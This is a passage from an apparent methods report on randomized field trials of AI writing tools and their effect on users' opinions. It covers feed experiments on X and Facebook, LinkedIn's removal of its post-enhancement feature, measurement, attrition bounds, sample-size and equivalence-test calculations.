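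Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in affective polarization in either direction. The results may differ because a chronological feed changes the whole mixture of news, entertainment and politics, while this experiment changed only the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Timing may also matter. Feelings towards the other party may depend partly on what someone read this week, whereas opinions about the war in Ukraine may depend more on what they have learned over months. If so, removing content could quickly change people's feelings without changing their opinions.

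### A longer test on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such an effect lasts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same method for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people on X, Facebook and Reddit. It tested five new ways of ranking or adding posts, such as promoting comments that show curiosity or compassion and inserting news from trustworthy outlets.

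Together, the five changes reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. This was one of ten main outcomes, and its P value was between 0.01 and 0.05, so it isn't strong evidence by itself, though the effect was in the same direction as in the shorter experiment. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' phones still showed the ordinary feeds, which probably made the effect smaller.

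The 0.027 s.d. effect is close to the Meta researchers' estimate for leaving Facebook, which wasn't significant after correction. Although only one study reports an effect, both estimates are consistent with feeds having a small effect on polarization.

The longer experiment also gives no sign that the effect grows with time. The change after several months was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. This is only weak evidence that effects level off, because the two experiments changed different things and measured polarization differently.

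We also can't assume that any of these results still hold on X. In a commentary quoted by EurekAlert!, Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker warned that what was true of Twitter four years earlier might not be relevant to X today. The 2023 experiment relied on the algorithm as it was then, and X could have changed it during those seven weeks without the researchers knowing.

### Giving people a writing tool and taking it away

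Suppose a platform removes its "Improve my post" button from a random half of the people who have used it for a year, and two months later their opinions are the same as those of the half who kept it. The button may never have affected their opinions, or it may have made both groups more enthusiastic about AI in schools during their first few weeks of using it, and that effect may have lasted. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because both groups had already used the button for a year.

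Writing tools don't make people follow new accounts, but their effects could last in other ways. Someone who stops using a tool after publishing 50 posts edited with it still has those posts on their profile, along with the followers and replies they attracted. They may also have picked up arguments the tool often used and keep making them without it, though nobody has shown that this happens.

To measure the effect of first exposure, researchers have to give the tool to people who haven't used one. A removal experiment is useful instead for learning what would happen if a company withdrew the button now.

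Suitable new users are not easy to find. If the button has been available for two years, people who have never pressed it are a bit like those who chose the chronological feed. They may dislike AI, enjoy writing or rarely post, and any of these could change how the tool affects them. New members or people in a country where the company hasn't yet released the tool would be better. The researchers would also need to ask participants about their chatbot use, since someone who has spent a year pasting in text from ChatGPT isn't really a new user.

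The trial could also include the group missing from the 2023 experiment. Some new users would get the tool and keep it, some would lose it after two months, and the rest would never have it. Suppose the people with the tool differ by 0.10 s.d. from those without it after two months. If the people who then lose it still differ by 0.10 s.d. from those who never had it two months later, the effect has lasted. If the difference is only 0.02 s.d., most of the effect has faded.

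New users may also be scarce, which makes the result less precise. On X, only 24% of participants had started on the chronological feed, and the standard error for switching the algorithm on was nearly twice that for switching it off (about 0.043 s.d. against 0.023). Researchers who simply recruit a platform's existing users could estimate the effect of losing a tool precisely but the effect of getting it only roughly. To avoid this, they would have to deliberately recruit many more new users than an ordinary sample would contain.

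## Choosing what to randomize

Once researchers have found people who are new to the tool, they have to decide what the control group will get instead. The button's measured effect on opinions may depend on whether that group gets no button or the same button with less slant.

### What each comparison measures

The simplest trial gives the tool to some people and withholds it from others, which measures the tool's total effect. People with an "Improve my post" button may write faster, write longer posts and post more often, and any of these could affect their opinions. Someone who posts about AI in schools ten times a month instead of twice will think about it more and get more replies, so their opinion might shift even if every edit were neutral. A company deciding whether to offer the tool needs this comparison, but it is a poor test of whether slant in the edits persuades people.

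*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a trial of this kind at 66 large firms. Workers with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI tool built into programs such as Word and Outlook, spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than workers without it. The researchers couldn't see what anybody wrote, so the trial can't show whether the emails themselves changed.

To isolate persuasion, researchers would give both groups a tool and make the two versions as similar as possible except in slant. This should be feasible, because when Tsirtsis and colleagues added a political viewpoint to the models' instructions, the slant of the edits moved in the expected direction. The tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. Researchers could adjust such an instruction until the slant on one topic roughly disappeared. They would then have to test other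 topics, because the same instruction could create a new slant on, for example, the minimum wage.

They would also have to decide what a corrected tool should do. The tool in the earlier scoring example moved a supporter's draft from 0.70 to 0.80 and an opponent's from 0.30 to 0.36. Its slant was the average shift, 0.08 toward support. It also moved each draft 0.02 further toward its writer's own side. A tool that left both scores unchanged would remove both effects, and nobody could tell which had mattered. To remove only the slant, the corrected tool should return drafts that score 0.72 and 0.28.

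Writers also need to like the two versions about equally. Röttger and colleagues found that writers liked the AI text less when it stuck closer to their own position. If people accept fewer suggestions from the corrected tool, the groups will differ in how much they use AI as well as in the slant of its suggestions. A small pilot would show whether this happens.

A third kind of trial compares two models, or two sets of instructions, that a company might use. For example, X could randomly remove the guideline that tilted Grok's explanations of abortion posts, then survey people who read the explanations. X would learn the effect of removing the guideline but not the reason for it, because the guideline also reduced the number of neutral claims. A null result would also be hard to interpret. Models from different companies mostly leaned the same way in the tests by Tsirtsis and colleagues,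 so swapping one for another may barely change the slant.

### Three groups and their contrasts

A factorial design varies two things at once, here whether people have a tool and whether it is slanted. That would normally take four groups, but nobody can have a slanted tool without having one, so three remain. Let N, C and U be the average opinion in the groups with no tool, the corrected tool and the usual tool.

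| Contrast | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| U − N | The whole effect of having the usual tool |
| C − N | The effect of getting help with writing, without the slant |
| U − C | The effect of the slant among people who have a tool |

The whole effect is the sum of the other two, since U − N = (C − N) + (U − C). Researchers can estimate both parts together with the equation

opinion = a + *h* × tool + *s* × slant + error

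where "tool" is 1 for everyone with either version and "slant" is 1 only for people with the usual version. Then *a* estimates N, *h* estimates C − N and *s* estimates U − C.

Suppose the groups' average support for AI in schools is 50.0 with no tool, 49.2 with the corrected tool and 50.0 with the usual one. A trial with only the usual tool and no tool would find no difference, so it would miss the effect of the slant. With all three groups, the researchers would see that help lowered support by 0.8 points, perhaps because using AI made people warier of it, and that the slant raised support by the same amount.

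### Ways to deliver the treatment

A platform can use a server-side switch, meaning its own computers decide which accounts see the button and which version they get. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023) describes an experiment that used one with 480,948 people who joined an online job platform in June and July 2021. For a random group, a writing service checked the profile description and underlined words to improve, while everyone else had the usual text box. Such a switch works on phones as well as computers and requires nothing from users. The jobseekers were new to the platform, so none had got used to having the service there.

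If a company is about to launch a tool anyway, it can choose at random who gets it first and use the people still waiting as the control group. This comparison lasts only until everybody has the tool, so a ten-week delay can't reveal an effect that takes a year to build up. Change.org staggered its release by country rather than at random, so the researchers had to assume that the countries would otherwise have followed parallel trends.

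When everyone already has the tool, researchers can still randomize an encouragement to use it, such as a tutorial, a reminder or a payment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) used a similar design. Researchers randomly chose scientific papers posted online in the first half of 2024 and sent their authors AI-generated feedback. They then ran an AI detector on what these authors and a control group posted over the next twelve months, to see whether the feedback had led people to use language models in their own writing.

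A rule can work in much the same way. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), researchers assigned 1,008 reviewers for a machine-learning conference to a conservative policy on using language models and 912 to a permissive one. They ran some of the reviews through a detector to see how much AI text each group had submitted. Rules and encouragements change behaviour only as far as people follow them, so researchers have to measure use in both groups.

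### An extension that edits the page

Researchers can also change what people see without the company's help, as the experiments on X showed. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) is a more recent precedent, and closer to a writing tool because it tested an AI feature, the summaries Google places on its results pages. The researchers recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a Chrome extension. For two weeks, the extension left search unchanged for 396 people, removed the summaries for 374, and sent 295 to AI Mode, Google's chat-style search.

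The extension deleted each summary as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In searches that triggered a summary, removing it raised clicks on outside websites from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. In searches that didn't trigger one, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66), which suggests that removing the summaries caused the extra clicks, rather than some other difference between the groups. A trial of writing tools could include a similar check by asking about a topic on which both versions of the tool have the same slant.

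Over 95% of people in these two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure. Keeping the change unnoticed would matter even more in a trial of persuasion, because people who guess that a study is about slant may answer the opinion survey differently. In the AI Mode group, the change was obvious and many more people dropped out. Some installed another extension to restore ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen logged these attempts, counted them as dropouts and treated that group's results as exploratory. Swapping one version of a writing tool for another should be about as hard to notice as a missing summary, but people would quickly notice if a familiar button were removed.

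For a writing tool, the extension could intercept a click on "Improve my post", send the draft to the researchers' own model and put the result in the usual box. The researchers would then control the model and its instructions, and could record every suggestion.

The drawback is the small sample. With groups of 396 and 374 people, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in opinion would extend about 0.14 s.d. either side of the estimate, which is far too wide to detect the effects that a mildly slanted tool is likely to have. Agarwal and Sen's extension also worked only in Chrome on a computer, and they had to rely on participants to report whether they had switched to another browser or device. The answers were similar in the two main groups. A keyboard app run by researchers could cover phones, but people would have to trust it with everything they type.

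### From the effect of assignment to the effect of use

In an encouragement design, some people in both groups use the tool. The complier effect is therefore the intention-to-treat effect divided by the change in use:

complier effect = difference in average opinion ÷ difference in the share who use the tool

Suppose 40,000 people have the button and a random half get a short tutorial about it. Afterwards, 30% of the tutorial group use the button, compared with 10% of the others, and the tutorial group is 0.01 s.d. more favourable to AI in schools. The estimated effect on compliers, the 20% of people who use the button only if they get the tutorial, is 0.01 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.05 s.d. The division also widens the interval fivefold, from between −0.01 and 0.03 to between −0.05 and 0.15. The estimate doesn't cover people who would use the button anyway, who may be the keenest users.

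In the Copilot trial, for example, access to Copilot saved an average of 1.3 hours of email a week, and the estimate for regular users was 3.6 hours. The ratio implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users. But "regular" meant using Copilot in more than half of the weeks, and the 3.6-hour estimate assumes that access had no effect on anyone else's email time. If occasional users also saved time, the estimate is too high. A trial of writing tools would have the same problem if it counted as users only people who press the button every week.

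The calculation also assumes that the tutorial affects opinions only by getting people to use the button. A cheerful tutorial about AI might make people favour AI in schools more, even if they never press the button. A dull tutorial would be safer, and so would an opinion topic unrelated to AI.

Reading other people's assisted posts breaks the assumption in a different way. Suppose that using the button moves a person by 0.05 s.d., and that reading posts written with it moves everyone who sees them by 0.02 s.d. Researchers give the button to some workplaces and not others, people mostly read their own colleagues' posts, and 20% of those with the button use it. The average shift in the workplaces with the button is 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.03 s.d. Dividing by 0.20 attributes the whole shift to the people who used the button and gives 0.15 s.d., three times the true effect of using it. The 0.03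 s.d. is still a correct estimate of the average effect of giving a workplace the button.

If the researchers instead assigned the button to individuals who all read the same feed, both groups would shift by 0.02 s.d. from reading. The difference between them would be 0.01 s.d., and the division would give the correct 0.05, but the effect of reading would cancel out. To measure both effects, researchers have to decide how to assign whole groups of connected people.

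### Outside chatbots and model updates

People in a group without the platform's tool can still use other AI tools. Around half of American adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Pew Research Center. Paid research participants use them too. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 33% to 46% of workers on a crowdsourcing site used language models for a paid summarizing task.

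Suppose half the people with the button use it and another 10% use an outside chatbot, while 30% of the people without the button use a chatbot. If each of these tools moves its users by 0.05 s.d. in the same direction, the groups will differ by (0.60 − 0.30) × 0.05 = 0.015 s.d. Researchers who counted only use of the button would divide this by 0.50 and get 0.03 s.d., which is 60% of the true effect of writing with AI. Dividing by the difference in all AI use, 0.30, would give the correct 0.05 s.d., but only because the example assumes every tool has the same effect.

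Corpus and colleagues expected people in all the countries they studied to use outside tools about equally, and their detector found similar levels before Change.org released its own tool. Those levels may have diverged afterwards if some people stopped using ChatGPT once the site offered to write their petitions. The estimates would then measure what the site's tool added when chatbots were already available. Change.org would want to know this effect, but it may be smaller than the effect of AI writing in general. Comparing the usual tool with a corrected one is less vulnerable to this problem because both groups have a built-in tool and about the same reasons to use outside ones.

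To detect substitution, the platform would need to log how much text people paste into the box and how long they spend typing. These are only hints, because someone who pastes 150 words may have written them in a word processor. The researchers should also ask people about their chatbot use, and an extension could record visits to chatbot sites if participants agree. General AI detectors can help, but they make mistakes. Corpus and colleagues built a detector for the site's own tool to estimate how many petitions involved it.

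For each use of the platform's own tool, the log should contain the draft, the suggestions displayed, the text the person published, and the exact model and instructions that produced the suggestions. Change.org tested its tool on some users for about half a year before the full release. The company kept changing the tool's instructions during that time, and the style of petitions shifted along with them. Corpus and colleagues had to leave out 82,781 petitions from those months because they didn't know who had the tool. With a log of who had which version, they could have treated those months as a series of small experiments.

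Researchers who run their own extension can avoid model updates by keeping an open-weight model on their own server. If they depend on a company's model, they can at least ensure that updates reach both groups on the same dates. Agarwal and Sen did this by enrolling people over three weeks and assigning each one at random on arrival, so any change Google made would have affected all the groups. Random assignment on arrival doesn't help when an update changes only one of two versions being compared, and researchers would then have to analyse the periods before and after the update separately.

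### What LinkedIn's withdrawal can show

Sometimes a company withdraws a tool for its own reasons, which gives researchers a natural experiment, a change they can study without having arranged it. LinkedIn announced on 30 July 2026 that it was removing its "enhance your post" feature. The removal covered the AI tools for messages as well as posts, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*, dates the removal to August and the arrival of its replacement, the proofreader, to September. Only paying Premium members get the proofreader, which marks each suggested change for them to review.

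The withdrawal doesn't seem to have made LinkedIn much less reliant on AI. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long form AI slop* reported that the detection company Pangram classed 41% of long posts there as AI-generated between April and June. Hutchinson's (2026) *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated* reported that another detection company, GPTZero, still flagged more than 40% of posts months after the removal. The companies used different detectors and samples, so the figures can't be used to detect a small change in either direction, but a collapse in AI writing would probably have been visible.

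One explanation is that few members used the button, as LinkedIn's chief executive had suggested in 2025. Another is that they moved to other tools. In Egypt Independent's *Even LinkedIn is getting tired of your AI-written posts* (2026), Dan Roth, LinkedIn's editor-in-chief, said that people "run it through Claude or Gemini or wherever" before posting. In either case, losing the button would have changed most people's writing very little, so researchers shouldn't expect much change in their opinions.

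A simple comparison of posts before and after August would also mix the effect of the removal with the effects of LinkedIn's other changes. The company had already stopped recommending some AI-written posts to strangers while it still offered a "rewrite with AI" button, according to Engadget's *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*. It then announced the removal together with stronger bot detection and a way for readers to flag a post as AI slop, which reduces the post's reach. By September, views of posts that LinkedIn classed as slop had fallen by 40%, which the company credited to better detection. If posts became less polished that autumn, it may have been because people were afraid of being flagged.

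Researchers could compare members who had often used the button with members who never had, since the crackdown applied to both groups. But the crackdown probably affected frequent users more, because more of their posts looked AI-written. The comparison would be much stronger if LinkedIn had removed the button from different accounts on different dates, in random order. LinkedIn could check its records to see whether it did.

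Even then, the records would mostly show the opinions people expressed. Researchers can still score old posts for slant, but they can't go back to July and ask people what they believed. The next company to withdraw a writing tool could solve both problems cheaply by leaving it on for a random 5% of users for a few months and running surveys. It would survey those users and a random sample of the others, both before the change and afterwards.

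## Measuring opinion and deciding how many people are needed

A platform already stores its users' posts, so scoring them is the easiest way to look for a change of opinion, but it is also the most misleading. In the laboratory study by Jakesch and colleagues, slanted writing tools shifted the opinions expressed in posts by about 0.5 s.d. and those in survey answers by only about 0.2 s.d. A trial with 63 people in each group would usually detect an effect of 0.5 s.d. But the tools wrote part of many of those posts, so the trial could get the same result even if nobody had changed their mind.

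### Measures that the tool can't write

The simplest alternative is a closed question in a survey away from the platform, such as how strongly someone supports AI in schools from 0 to 100, which leaves the tool no text to rewrite. The main risk is that people guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. Jakesch and colleagues tried to prevent this by not asking their main question immediately after the writing task. When they later asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Dolan reported that the survey in the standardized testing experiment also covered unrelated topics to hide its purpose. A field trial could hide its purpose better by having a polling company ask about AI in schools among a dozen other issues, without mentioning the writing tool.

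Participants can still have a chatbot fill in the survey for them. According to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026), researchers at Pew see AI-generated answers as a growing threat but think that rigorous polling remains reliable. Suppose chatbots answer for 10% of the people in each group, and the chatbots' answers are unrelated to those people's opinions. A true effect of 0.03 s.d. would then look like 0.027, and the trial would need about 23% more people to detect it. The problem would be worse if having the writing tool also made people more willing to use AI for surveys, because the groups' answers could then differ without any persuasion.

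Researchers could also ask people to write a few sentences about AI in schools with the tool switched off, then have raters score the text without knowing which group each writer was in. This would show whether people keep making the tool's arguments without its help. But some would paste in text from a chatbot, and others may have picked up the tool's enthusiastic style without its opinions. Raters also disagree, and when Jakesch and colleagues had more than one person label a sentence, the labels matched 84% of the time. The closed questions should come before any writing task, since writing about an issue can shift what people say they think.

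A delayed follow-up repeats the closed questions some weeks after people last used the tool. It separates a lasting change in opinion from the effect of arguments still fresh in someone's mind. Jakesch and colleagues did not run one, but they later invited participants from the experiment and its pilots back to learn about the results, and 1,469 people completed that task. Asking one opinion question before the explanation would have given some evidence on whether the shift had lasted. The disadvantage of waiting is that more people drop out.

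To test whether people act on an opinion, researchers could give each participant $5 to keep or to donate to an organisation campaigning for or against AI in schools. Giving up money is presumably better evidence of a belief than ticking a box, but few people may donate. Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in the share who give to one side would take nearly 15,000 people per experimental group.

Records of which accounts people follow are easier to collect, and in the X experiment the accounts people followed changed along with their opinions. But these records are harder to interpret in a trial of writing tools. If the tool makes someone's posts more enthusiastic, enthusiasts may start following that person, who may follow some of them back out of politeness.

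A closed question is the best choice for the main outcome because it is quick, works the same way in both groups and gives an answer for everyone who takes the survey. The other measures can help explain the result. For example, if survey answers shift but donations and unassisted writing don't, the change in opinion may be superficial.

### Which opinions could move

Whether the trial detects an effect could depend on which survey questions it asks. On X, switching the algorithm on changed people's policy priorities and views of current events but not their partisanship. Iyer and Schroeder (2023) argue in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies...* that surveys of stable attitudes seldom respond to short-term product changes. Most people have settled views on anything they consider important, and a product change alters only one of their sources of information.

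A few weeks of edited posts have little chance of changing someone's party identity, which they may have held for decades and share with their family and friends. A view about a criminal investigation that began last month depends much more on what someone has recently read or written. Priorities may be even easier to change. A person can change their mind about whether inflation matters more than climate change without abandoning a belief about either, and the issue they have been writing about is likely to come to mind first.

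A trial should therefore measure opinions on the specific topics on which the tool has a known slant. It can also measure party identity, but a null result there would be weak evidence about whether the tool persuades people on other questions. Similarly, a tool that shifts opinions on an unfamiliar issue such as AI in schools won't necessarily shift them on abortion.

Iyer and Schroeder recommend adding questions about specific experiences to make null results easier to interpret. They cite an internal Facebook study that found no effect of large algorithm changes on general well-being, and whose researchers proposed asking people instead about what they had encountered. In a trial of writing tools, researchers could ask whether someone had recently published a post that stated their view more strongly than they would have themselves. If the group with the tool reported this more often but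 its opinions hadn't moved, the researchers would know that people had noticed the edits and kept their views.

Asking several questions on each topic is better than asking one, because individual answers are noisy. The same person might answer 60 on Monday and 70 on Thursday without having changed their mind. If half the variance in answers is such noise, the trial needs twice as many people as it would with a perfect measure. Averaging four equally good questions about the same opinion reduces the noise to a fifth of the variance, so the trial needs only 25% more people than with a perfect measure.

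### Choosing the outcome in advance

With so many possible measures, researchers could easily find an effect that isn't there. Twelve topics, three measures and two survey dates give 72 comparisons. Even if the tool had no effect, about 5% of them, or three or four, would be significant by chance. Someone who saw the results before choosing which comparisons to emphasize could sincerely believe that the significant ones were the important ones.

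To prevent this, researchers publicly register the main outcome before they collect the data. For a writing tool, they should also register which way the tool leans on each topic, based on tests of its edits. Otherwise, they could count any shift as persuasion after the fact. They should specify how they will combine the questions, when they will ask them and how they will handle missing answers. Gauthier and colleagues registered their X experiment with the American Economic Association. They combined all their questions on policy and current news into a single index, partly to deal with the problem of testing many outcomes.

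Researchers who want several main outcomes need a larger sample. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes, so with ten outcomes each has to be significant at 0.5%. Keeping the same chance of detecting a given effect on any single outcome takes about 70% more people.

### When more people drop out of one group

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but researchers can compare only the people who answer the final survey. Suppose 10,000 people get the button and 10,000 don't, and 8,400 of the first group answer compared with 8,000 of the second. Perhaps the button kept an extra 400 people in the study, and those people were already keen on AI. If their support for AI in schools was 1 s.d. above average, they would raise their group's average by 0.048 s.d. even if the button had changed nobody's mind.

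Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, worked out how far such dropout could distort a result. The method, now known as Lee bounds, first calculates how much of the fuller group is extra:

share to remove = (84% − 80%) ÷ 84% = 4.8%

The 8,400 people in the button group who answered include 400 extra people. Nobody knows which 400 they are, so the researchers calculate the two extreme cases. Removing the 400 most favourable answers from the full button group and recalculating the difference gives the lower bound. Removing the 400 least favourable instead gives the upper bound. If the answers follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.10 s.d., so an estimate of 0.03 s.d. would have bounds of about −0.07 and 0.13.

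Lee developed the method to analyse a trial of Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people. Lee wanted to know whether training raised hourly wages, but only people with jobs had wages to compare, and the programme affected who had a job. For wages four years later, filling in the missing values with the highest and lowest plausible ones gave a range of possible effects from −75% to 80%. Lee's method ruled out effects below −3.7% or above 11.2%, even after allowing for chance.

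The narrower range is valid only if assignment affects dropout in one direction. The button may keep some people in the study, but it can't also drive others away. If it kept 400 enthusiasts and drove out 400 sceptics, the response rates would be equal and the bounds would not reflect the difference between the groups. Researchers can look for this by comparing the baseline opinions of the people who remain in each group. The bounds also apply only to people who would have answered whichever group they were in.

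By the same bell-curve calculation, the gap in dropout in the X experiment (22.7% against 20.9%) could move an estimate by up to about 0.055 s.d. If the gap was the same among people who started on the chronological feed, their 0.12 s.d. shift would have bounds of roughly 0.07 and 0.18, before allowing for chance. This fits what Gauthier and colleagues concluded using Lee bounds.

The same gap would be a serious problem in a trial looking for an effect of 0.03 s.d. Even by chance, response rates would typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points with 17,400 people per group and 80% answering, which would put the bounds about 0.015 s.d. on either side of the estimate. Ferman and Ponczek note that bounds of this kind are often too wide to be useful. Researchers can narrow them by using people's other characteristics, but this can distort the results when there are few people in each category.

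Preventing dropout is better than correcting for it. Researchers can pay both groups equally for the final survey and keep contacting people who haven't answered, whichever group they are in. Lee also notes that more intensive data collection can solve the problem of non-response.

### Where the sample size comes from

The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the effect. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.

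A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would give a significant result only half the time, because about half of the estimates would fall below it. By convention, researchers want to succeed 80% of the time. On a bell curve, 80% of estimates lie above a point 0.84 standard errors below the centre, so the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give the same figure. Writing *d* for the true effect:

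*d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*)

*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

The formula divides by the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Rearranging it gives the smallest detectable effect for a group of *n* people, √(15.7/*n*).

A baseline survey can considerably reduce the number of people needed. Most of the variation in final answers comes from differences that existed before the trial. If someone supported AI in schools at the start and still does, their high score isn't evidence that the button had an effect. Subtracting the answers predicted from the baseline reduces this variation, which makes any effect easier to detect. If the baseline explains a share R² of the variance in final answers, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − R². A correlation of 0.7 between baseline and final answers gives an R² of 0.49, which roughly halves the required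 sample.

| True average effect | People per group, no baseline | Baseline explains 50% | Baseline explains 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s.d. | 390 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.10 s.d. | 1,570 | 780 | 310 |
| 0.03 s.d. | 17,400 | 8,700 | 3,500 |
| 0.01 s.d. | 157,000 | 78,000 | 31,000 |

In the X experiment, Gauthier and colleagues asked about partisanship and feelings towards the parties in both surveys. The precision of the result implies that people's earlier answers and other characteristics explained over 90% of the variance. They had no earlier answers on policy and current news, so they relied on party, age and similar characteristics, which seem to have explained a little under half of the variance. Opinions on AI in schools are probably less stable than partisanship, so an R² of 0.5 is a safer assumption than 0.9.

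*Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* criticizes the common practice of measuring outcomes only after treatment, because it gives imprecise estimates and can miss small effects. Also asking for people's opinions weeks before treatment, as in the experiment on four political issues, gives most of the gain in precision with less risk that stating an opinion commits people to it.

The table gives the number of people who answer the final survey. If 22% drop out, as in the X experiment, the researchers have to start with about 28% more.

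### What happens when few people use the tool

The effects in the table are intention-to-treat effects, so they shrink when few people press the button. If the button shifts its users' opinions by 0.10 s.d. and half the group uses it, the average effect is 0.05 s.d. and the trial needs 6,300 people per group instead of 1,570. If a fifth use it, the average effect is 0.02 s.d. and the trial needs 39,000 per group. The required sample is proportional to one over the square of the share who use the tool. If some of the control group use similar tools, the difference in use between the groups replaces that share.

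Far more people are needed when low use is combined with a mild slant. The earlier rough calculation, in which one person in five used a mildly slanted tool, gave an average effect of 0.005 s.d. Detecting that without a baseline would take about 630,000 people per group. A large platform has plenty of accounts, but getting that many people to answer a survey would be hard.

Recruiting likely users is much cheaper than recruiting more people. If researchers recruit people who post often about public issues, and 60% of them use the button, detecting a 0.10 s.d. effect on users takes about 4,400 people per group. They have to use past behaviour to choose these people before the lottery, so that the comparison stays random. The result would apply only to frequent posters, so the researchers would need to estimate separately how much the rest of the platform uses the tool.

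### Why small studies exaggerate

Gauthier and colleagues recruited as many people as their budget allowed, without calculating a sample size in advance. For the group that started on the chronological feed, the interval of 0.04 to 0.21 s.d. implies a standard error of about 0.043. The smallest detectable effect was therefore 2.8 × 0.043, or about 0.12 s.d., which is also the effect they found.

An estimate from this group had to exceed 1.96 × 0.043, or 0.084 s.d., to be significant. If the true effect was 0.05 s.d., only an overestimate could have been significant. Gelman and Carlin define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of significant estimates divided by the true effect. They put it at 1.12 for a study with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and show that it grows quickly when that chance falls below 50%.

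If the true effect on X was 0.12 s.d., significant estimates would average about 0.13. If it was 0.05 s.d., about one study in five would get a significant result, and the estimates from those studies would average 0.11, more than twice the true effect. The published estimate of 0.12 is close to what we'd expect from a significant result in either case. The experiment is still good evidence that the effect was above zero, but much weaker evidence about its size.

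Gelman and Carlin's main example shows how misleading a significant result can be when a study has too few people. A study of 2,972 people reported that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely than others to have a girl as their first child. Other research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the true difference were 1 point, a study of this size would rarely get a significant result. When it did, the estimate would be about eight times too large on average, and it would be in the wrong direction 19% of the time.

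Lakens (2025) argues in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* that researchers shouldn't make these calculations routinely because other methods explain the problem better, such as teaching people about the smallest estimate that could be significant (0.084 s.d. in the X example). Gelman replied that he still recommends the calculations, mainly because they show what goes wrong when people pay attention only to significant results. Both agree that selecting results for significance inflates effect estimates. If researchers publish every result, an unbiased experiment doesn't exaggerate effects on average, which is another reason to register a trial and commit to publishing it.

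Planners who put a published effect straight into the sample-size formula risk recruiting too few people. An effect of 0.12 s.d. calls for about 1,090 people per group, but if the true effect is 0.05 s.d., a trial of that size will miss it about four times in five. Pilot results carry the same risk, because pilots are small and researchers tend to follow up the promising ones. Jakesch and colleagues successfully used pilot results to choose their sample size, but they were testing a strongly slanted tool that everyone in the treatment groups saw.

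### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

If the trial finds nothing significant, people will want to know whether the tool is harmless. Cunningham called the public discussion of Meta's null results "distressingly non-quantitative", because most of it was about whether the changes had an effect, rather than how large an effect the data could rule out. An equivalence test can be used to check whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen size.

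The researchers first choose a margin, which is the smallest effect that would matter. They then run two tests, one of whether the data rule out an effect at or above the margin, and the other of whether they rule out an equally large effect in the opposite direction. If both succeed, the researchers can conclude that any effect is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error at its own end.)

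The partisanship result from X shows why the margin has to be chosen before anyone sees the results. For people who switched the algorithm on, the estimate was −0.004 s.d. with a P value of 0.824, which implies a 90% interval of roughly −0.034 to 0.026. With a margin of 0.05 s.d., the switch had no effect large enough to matter, but with a margin of 0.02 s.d., the result is inconclusive. Someone who had already seen the interval could pick the margin that gave the answer they wanted.

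An effect can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. If a very large trial found a shift of 0.010 s.d. with an interval from 0.005 to 0.015, the tool would almost certainly have some effect, but it would be well inside a margin of 0.03.

No statistical rule determines the margin, but it helps to translate it into votes. When support for a proposal is near 50%, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 50 percentage points, so a shift of 0.03 s.d. is 1.5 points and 0.01 s.d. is half a point. A half-point shift would reverse a referendum result of 50.4% to 49.6%, so an election regulator might want a margin of 0.01. A company deciding whether to rewrite its model's instructions might instead compare the tool with other influences. On Cunningham's figures, affective polarization has grown by just under 0.03 s.d. a year, so a margin of 0.03 would rule out an effect on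 polarization larger than about one year's growth.

The margin is the smallest effect that would matter, not a prediction of the tool's effect. Gelman and Carlin warn that researchers who plan around the smallest effect that would matter often assume an effect larger than the true one. A trial designed to detect 0.03 s.d. will probably find nothing significant if the true effect is 0.01. That result is useful if the trial is large enough to rule out 0.03, which takes more people than detecting it. If the tool has no effect, an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test requires 17.1 ÷ margin² people per group, or about 19,000 for a margin of 0.03. If the true effect is half the margin, it requires about 55,000 per group.

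Using the regulator's margin of 0.01 would require about 171,000 people per group. A baseline survey that explains half the variance would reduce this to about 86,000 per group, or 172,000 in total, which is nearly as many as joined all the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments together.

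## Effects that spread from writers to readers

The sample sizes worked out so far assume that one person's answer doesn't depend on whether somebody else has the tool. Statisticians call this the stable unit treatment value assumption and call a violation of it interference, which recruiting more people can't fix. Most drug trials satisfy the assumption, because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient's blood pressure. A trial of an "Improve my post" button violates it, because participants publish the edited posts and other participants read them.

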